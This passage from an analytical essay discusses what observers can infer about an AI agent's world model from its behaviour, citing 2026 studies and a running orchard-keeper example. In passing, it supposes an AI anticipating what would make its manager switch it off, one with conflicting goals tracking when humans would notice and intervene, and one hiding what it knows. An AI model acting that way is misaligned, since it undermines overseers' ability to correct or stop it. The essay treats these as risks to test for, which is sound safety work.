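These bounds are probably too optimistic for an agent with limited capacity, because they assume a grounded agent, which has accurate beliefs about every variable in the training environment, including those that never affected its decisions. If an AI had never needed to track blood pressure, many more world models could fit its behaviour, and the observer could rule out even less.

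### Competence at some goals but not others

*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines which parts of an agent's world model an observer can rely on when the agent, like real agents, is good at some goals and bad at others. It proves that any suboptimal agent that bases its actions only on its current state and goal will fall below any fixed standard on some sufficiently long goal. The paper therefore tests each transition separately, using goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition. If the agent does well on these goals, an observer can estimate the transition's probability from its choices with a small error. At a goal depth of 100, the paper reports a guaranteed error of 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 under the earlier theorem by Richens and colleagues.

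One experiment used a maze with 625 positions and an agent that planned with a model built from limited experience. When a key and a door were placed at transitions that had passed the test, the agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When a pen and paper were placed at transitions that had failed, it behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops. The agent and the maze were the same in both cases. Someone who had seen the agent only with the key and door would have had no reason to expect trouble with the pen and paper.

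To run the test, the observer needs a good independent estimate of each transition's probability, so the test works only for things the observer already understands. Lu and colleagues prove that observing behaviour cannot replace this check. If an agent fails at a set of goals, an observer can construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour meets the standard. An observer who assumes the agent is competent may therefore infer a world model that explains its actions but is wrong about the world.

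Rarely used actions are another weak point, as they were for MuZero. According to *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026), a model trained on too narrow a range of actions can predict the results of usual behaviour accurately but make much larger errors about the alternatives. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) shows that even an observer who knows the agent's world model and planning method may be unable to tell how much each contributes to the agent's poor performance, however many episodes they watch, because this can depend on what untried actions would have done. A new goal is likely to require some of those actions.

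### An AI that has to predict people

One worry is that an AI will predict people only as well as its own goal requires. The usual reply is that any agent acting among people needs a good model of them. Each view seems right about some predictions. Suppose an AI runs a paperclip factory. It has to predict when the staff will arrive, what pay they will accept and what would make the manager switch it off. If it handles many varied situations of this kind well, its predictions about them should be close to ours. But it has little reason to predict whether night shifts make people lonely, unless loneliness affects whether they resign.

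If the owner now tells the AI to look after the staff's welfare, an observer using the shortcut will assume that it understands loneliness as well as it understands pay. It may understand loneliness less well, like the dyke keeper on the first morning in the orchard. An AI built on a language model should do better, because it will have read a great deal about loneliness before anyone gave it a goal, but it may not use what it knows.

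An AI whose goals conflicted with ours would also have a strong reason to predict when people would notice and intervene, so we shouldn't assume that an AI ignorant about human welfare is equally ignorant about human oversight.

### Forecasting in practice

A forecaster can reasonably expect an AI to share their predictions about things that happen often and matter to most of its tasks, such as how a tool works or how long a delivery takes. An AI that was wrong about these would fail at many of its goals, and people would notice. The two are also more likely to agree where they have learned from the same records.

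The forecaster needs to test directly what the AI knows about rare events, actions it has seldom taken, and anything its earlier goals gave it no reason to track. One simple test is to ask the AI for probabilities in cases where the forecaster knows the outcome, without mentioning any stakes. The keeper would put the chance of frost at 30 per cent every morning. These answers are calibrated but never vary, so the forecaster also has to check whether the probabilities are higher on the mornings when frost occurs. If an AI has a reason to hide what it knows, its internals and its choices on tasks with known goals would be useful further evidence.

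If the forecaster still can't tell which world model the AI has, they can work out its best action under each plausible one. On a frosty morning, the keeper will heat the orchard with or without the forecast, so the forecaster can predict this confidently. On a frost-free morning, the keeper's action depends on whether it has the forecast, so the forecaster has to include both possibilities in the prediction.

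The AI's past behaviour is least informative just after its goals or surroundings change, because it still has the world model that suited its old task. Its operators can shorten this period by telling it exactly what has changed and giving it records from the new setting. They can also limit the damage any one mistake could do until the AI has passed the relevant tests. For rare events such as floods, having the AI practise on simulations or old records would be better than waiting for a real one.
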